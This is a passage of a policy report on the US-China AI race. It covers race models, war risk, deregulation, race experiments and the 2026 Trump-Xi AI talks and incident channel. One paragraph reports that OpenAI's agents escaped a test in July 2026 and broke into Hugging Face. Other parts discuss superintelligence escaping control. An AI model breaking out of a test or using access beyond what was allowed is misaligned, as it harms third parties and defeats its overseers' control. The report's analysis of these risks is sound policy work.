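But the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 6, because the leader is now careful and still wins most of the time. Whether holding back alone is foolish therefore depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one, weighed against a nine-point drop in the chance of catastrophe. The calculation also assumes that the Chinese developer is exactly as careless as an American one that races.

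Governments have options besides racing and stopping. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States give away what it learns about controlling AI, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would work best for methods that don't also make AI more capable, but it can be hard to separate advances in control from advances in capability.

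### Being overtaken or attacked

The United States could also start a race and then lose it. If China is not racing to build superintelligence now, American preparations to dominate China could persuade it to begin. Rendall and colleagues think the country that is ahead has little to gain from provoking a race. But Chinese leaders can't get more chips simply by ordering it, so in the next few years provoking China would probably change its intentions more than its position in the race.

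War is a more serious danger, because each side's precautions can frighten the other. This security dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A large data centre looks much the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a system for finding submarines. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because of its size. That has become harder to believe now that OpenAI needs enormous data centres to serve its users and train its models.

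Rendall and colleagues describe several ways for the rivalry to end in war:

- AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may think they would win.
- Faster military systems leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such a decision.
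- A country that expects its rival's AI to find its submarines or stop its missiles might attack before it loses the ability to retaliate.
- Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict is already possible.

A preventive attack is the most dramatic of these, and Katzke and Futerman explain why a country might consider one. The United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if China didn't realize the technology's importance, couldn't see the project, or believed it could still win. But if China is unaware, there is no reason to race. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret. And if China thinks it can win, the race must be close, so nobody has time to be careful. They also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly went to war, though this is weak evidence of what a government would do because the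 players faced no real consequences.

There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, though they think this would change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

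*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack would deter states from racing to dominate AI, because a state that came close would invite sabotage by its rivals, starting with cyberattacks. But cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a large programme, and bombing data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to avoid. If China is willing to attack an American project, deterrence might work, but a miscalculation could be disastrous. If it isn't, there is less danger of war, but the threat of attack won't restrain the race.

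### Deregulation on both sides

Competition can also weaken the rules that governments set for developers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove. He disputes the three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules slow developers significantly, and that winning the race with little oversight brings more security than danger.

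As evidence on whether leads last, Abiri cites a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap has not kept closing since then, but American models are still only months ahead. If a country repeals a safety rule to gain a month, the added risk may last much longer than the advantage.

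Abiri cites other industries as evidence that rules needn't be slow. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress changed the system, partly by letting them charge companies fees. In Britain, financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though stronger firms may have been more likely to complete the tests. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year and burdened small ones most. These examples show that a well-staffed regulator can work quickly, but they are little help in estimating how long it takes to test a frontier model for dangers that nobody fully understands.

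Abiri also answers the argument that democracies must build AGI first to give it good values. He replies that if model weights leak or spies steal them, the first builder can't control what other people do with its model, however good its intentions. His main example is mistaken. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked, but Meta released them openly. It was the first Llama model whose weights leaked, in 2023. Closed laboratories guard their weights more carefully, but a government that wants a lead in AI still has good reason to worry about theft.

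It is less clear that deregulation is mutual. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Abiri suggests that competition was one reason, though he admits that outsiders have to infer the government's motives. The final rules still required security assessments and controls on content, so Chinese developers faced more compulsory checks before a public release than American ones. British ministers delayed an AI bill because they worried about losing investment, but that investment could go to the United States as easily as to China.

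The best-documented American case is the executive order that Trump called off in May 2026, when the race argument weakened a voluntary safety measure but did not stop it.

### Does the wording itself change behaviour?

The models show what rational players would do if they held certain beliefs, but not whether calling AI a race leads them to hold those beliefs. Experiments can test how people behave under competition, and occasionally how the wording affects their behavior.

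Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a two-person AI race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

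The data supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that people race because they see others racing.

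The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. Being ahead made players more careful only when both had chosen safely in the previous round, and this result was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Because the researchers found these patterns after looking at the data, somebody should repeat the experiment before policymakers rely on it. In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it, while a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everybody.

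The lack of any difference between 60 and 90 per cent fits poorly with Roussel and colleagues' expectation that states will pause as they become more afraid of catastrophe. People playing for small stakes may not behave much like governments, but the result suggests that competitors who are watching each other may give little weight to the size of the danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han gave everybody the same competition, described in the same way. A 2004 study by the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross changed only the name. Students played a prisoner's dilemma with identical rules and payoffs, but some heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game". About a third cooperated in the first round under the Wall Street name, and about two-thirds under the Community name. Words can matter when people know little else about a situation. Governments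 know much more about each other than those students did, and have more to lose, so the effect on them could be far smaller.

The Cold War is a closer comparison, although nobody can test how it would have gone if politicians had used different words. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. The United States still continued a build-up that eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in a gap had helped create support for new weapons, and that support continued after the belief faded. But the rivalry was real, and the armed forces wanted more missiles anyway, so the phrase "missile gap" can't explain the whole build-up.

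Nuclear history also shows people accepting risks they didn't understand because they feared a rival more. A 2017 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found that the leaders of the American nuclear programme went ahead with tests without being confident about their effects on the atmosphere, because they were more worried that deterrence would fail. Biologists were more cautious in 1975. After a voluntary pause in research on recombinant DNA, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to continue under strict safety rules. They weren't competing for military dominance, though, which probably made the agreement much easier.

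There is little evidence so far that American rhetoric pushed China into a race. China's 2017 AI plan came before most of that rhetoric. Official Chinese interest in general AI has grown since Washington began discussing a Manhattan Project for AI, but the success of ChatGPT and DeepSeek would have encouraged that anyway. The best evidence of an effect is the complaint about the Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, which is one person's account. American chip controls probably influenced Beijing more than any speech, because Chinese companies could see exactly what they had lost.

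## Has the race framing prevented cooperation between the two governments?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, while Trump's officials kept calling it a race America had to win. So the race framing hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. It is harder to tell whether it has kept them from agreeing on anything useful, because they haven't yet carried out most of what they announced.

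Critics say race language destroys the trust that joint safety work needs. To cooperate on safety, a government may have to tell its rival that one of its systems has failed, or what it tests for. If each side thinks the other wants to dominate it, each will exploit the other's admissions and suspect a trick in any offer of talks. The complaint about the Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai concerned politics inside China. People in China who argued for guardrails presumably had to explain why their country should hold back for one that was seeking "global dominance".

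Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, thinks the US can keep its lead in AI and still agree to limits with China. In a speech on November 10 he said the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He added that a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

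### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

At the Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026). Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI as well as Nvidia's H200 chips. The Next Web considered this more a procedural signal than a policy. In July the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would use the first talks to try to agree on basic terms, such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

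Those talks took place in New York on September 20, alongside trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. Beijing accepted the idea within a week. When Xi's visit to Washington ended, the Chinese government published a list of results that included a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

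Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions the next day, back in Washington. Trump told reporters that "super intelligence", his name for AI, "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

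A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported. The two presidents may not spend much time on AI there, because they also have to discuss unfinished tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.

| Measure | What exists on paper | What was operating by early December 2026 |
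|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments announced it in matching terms | Officials met in September, but it is unclear whether the round due in November took place |
| Incident channel | Both governments agreed to set one up | It was not working in mid-November |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | No published text, only Bessent's description | Nothing that outsiders can check |
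| "Joint guardrails" | Only Trump's announcement | Nothing |
| Military crisis communication | A promise to conclude a memorandum | No memorandum had been announced when the September summit ended |

The incident channel is the most practical item, but people familiar with the discussions said in mid-November that it had not yet started. Until then, senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a digest of other outlets' reporting.

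### What each side says it agreed to

The two governments' accounts of the September summit match closely. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but they use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese list calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording", but the ministry did not adopt the term.

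The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report, reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions or joint guardrails, and the only new agreement it reports is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

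The US government had not published its own account of the talks when Bloomberg reported on them in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which ran in The Straits Times. The American version therefore comes from what Bessent and Trump told journalists, and Bessent described the military promise in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing where to fly, but the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

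Bessent may still be describing a real agreement, since Xi could have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to write down. But because only the US side has described the agreement, it gives China very little to keep to.

### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Lima in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Bessent's promise covers a wider range of operations. But both governments included the 2024 promise in their own accounts of the meeting, so it is better confirmed than the one from Shenzhen.

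The nuclear promise was also easier to make because American policy already required a human in nuclear launch decisions, and neither government had shown any wish to automate them. The promise includes no inspections, and a country could break it by changing software that no outsider can see. It is still useful because each side has said publicly what it considers unacceptable, which may strengthen officials who resist automation at home.

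Extending the promise to ordinary warfare raises questions that the nuclear promise avoided. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. A commander might approve a whole operation, or somebody might have to approve every strike. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, which hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person checking every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, which might not be enough to catch a mistake.

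### Did the race language do damage?

The most direct evidence that the race framing prevented cooperation comes from Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was using the race argument against a joint safety measure that he had the power to approve. Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails, although the United States was still ahead and the dispute over chips had got worse. KJZZ links the timing to a series of technology outages that had put him under pressure. The race argument may therefore have delayed guardrails more than it prevented them, but the two governments have not yet written any, so the delay may not be over.

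Chinese suspicion also fits the critics' theory. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected the United States to tighten controls on Chinese AI, which it did two months later.

China's complaints around the Shenzhen summit were about that decision, though, not the word "race". Its foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new chip rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. At the White House in September, Xi had said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*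 (2026)). That is both an appeal for cooperation and an argument against export controls.

Critics can reply that the language and the controls should be judged together, since officials used the race to justify the controls. That is a fair point, but it makes the effect of the language alone very hard to isolate. The two governments would also distrust each other over issues such as Taiwan and Chinese hacking even if nobody had ever mentioned a race. And the Chinese debate on safety continued after the Action Plan. The party journal *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion 16 months later, so the people who complained in Shanghai evidently didn't lose the argument, though they may have had a harder time making it.

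The 2026 record supports Bessent's view that competition and agreements can coexist. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug two days after the chip rule came out. But every limit Bessent has described leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. The real test of his view would be a proposed limit that required the country in the lead to slow down, and Trump's comment in September suggests the first answer would be no.

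It isn't obvious that a lead makes an agreement more likely, despite Bessent's further claim that a lead helps. A country that is behind may suspect that any limit would keep it there, as China Daily did when American AI companies proposed moderating the pace. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, once the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. One rivalry can't establish a general rule, and a lead might still protect the United States if it and China reach no agreement.

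### Where the two countries' documents overlap

The US and China may share concerns about AI even if their governments distrust each other. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, official standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed. They then judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

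| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that nobody can explain or that fail in unusual conditions | Testing models, simulated attacks, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data and compute |

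The two governments overlap most on uncontroversial goals, such as making AI reliable. On dangerous capabilities, which matter most to people who believe in a race to AGI, they used similar words for rather different things. The question in American documents was how much a model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what that person could find online. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft and removed them from a later one.

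Both sides worried about the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore suggest that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists, whom both regard as enemies. They also suggest leaving the safety of ordinary commercial products to international standards bodies and keeping national security out of those meetings.

The study describes an earlier period, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's now-revoked order on AI. Chinese documents, by contrast, now contain more about losing control of AI. The researchers settled disagreements about labels by discussion and did not calculate how often their labels had matched. Two of the eight researchers, Kristy Loke and Jeffrey Ding, have also criticised the race narrative elsewhere.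 The team acknowledges that shared concerns don't show which talks would be most valuable, and written policy can't show what either government would give up.

### Agreements that don't need trust

A hotline is the standard example of a measure worth having even if the other side cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other very little. It gave away no secrets, and either side could ignore a message it didn't believe.

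AI gives governments a new reason to want a direct line to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company based in the United States. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American attack. US officials could have called quickly to explain that the agents had escaped from a test, and given technical details to help the bank shut them out. The details would matter because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

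A hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Governments may also keep quiet about embarrassing incidents, especially ones that would reveal how capable their models are. The new channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed in advance what they must report and how soon, but they have not published any such rules.

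Shared test methods don't require much trust either. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Chinese testers could use an American method on a Chinese model without showing anyone the model or the result, and China would benefit from finding a dangerous flaw even if American companies ignored theirs. The main risk is that a detailed test, such as one that checks whether a model can help make a virus more dangerous, may also serve as a list of useful steps. The governments would therefore have to share general methods and keep the most sensitive questions private.

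If the two countries agreed to cap the size of training runs or to pause together, one that secretly broke the deal could gain the lead that the other had given up. Such a deal would need inspectors in data centres, or some other way to check where the chips are and what they are being used for. Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 goes that far.
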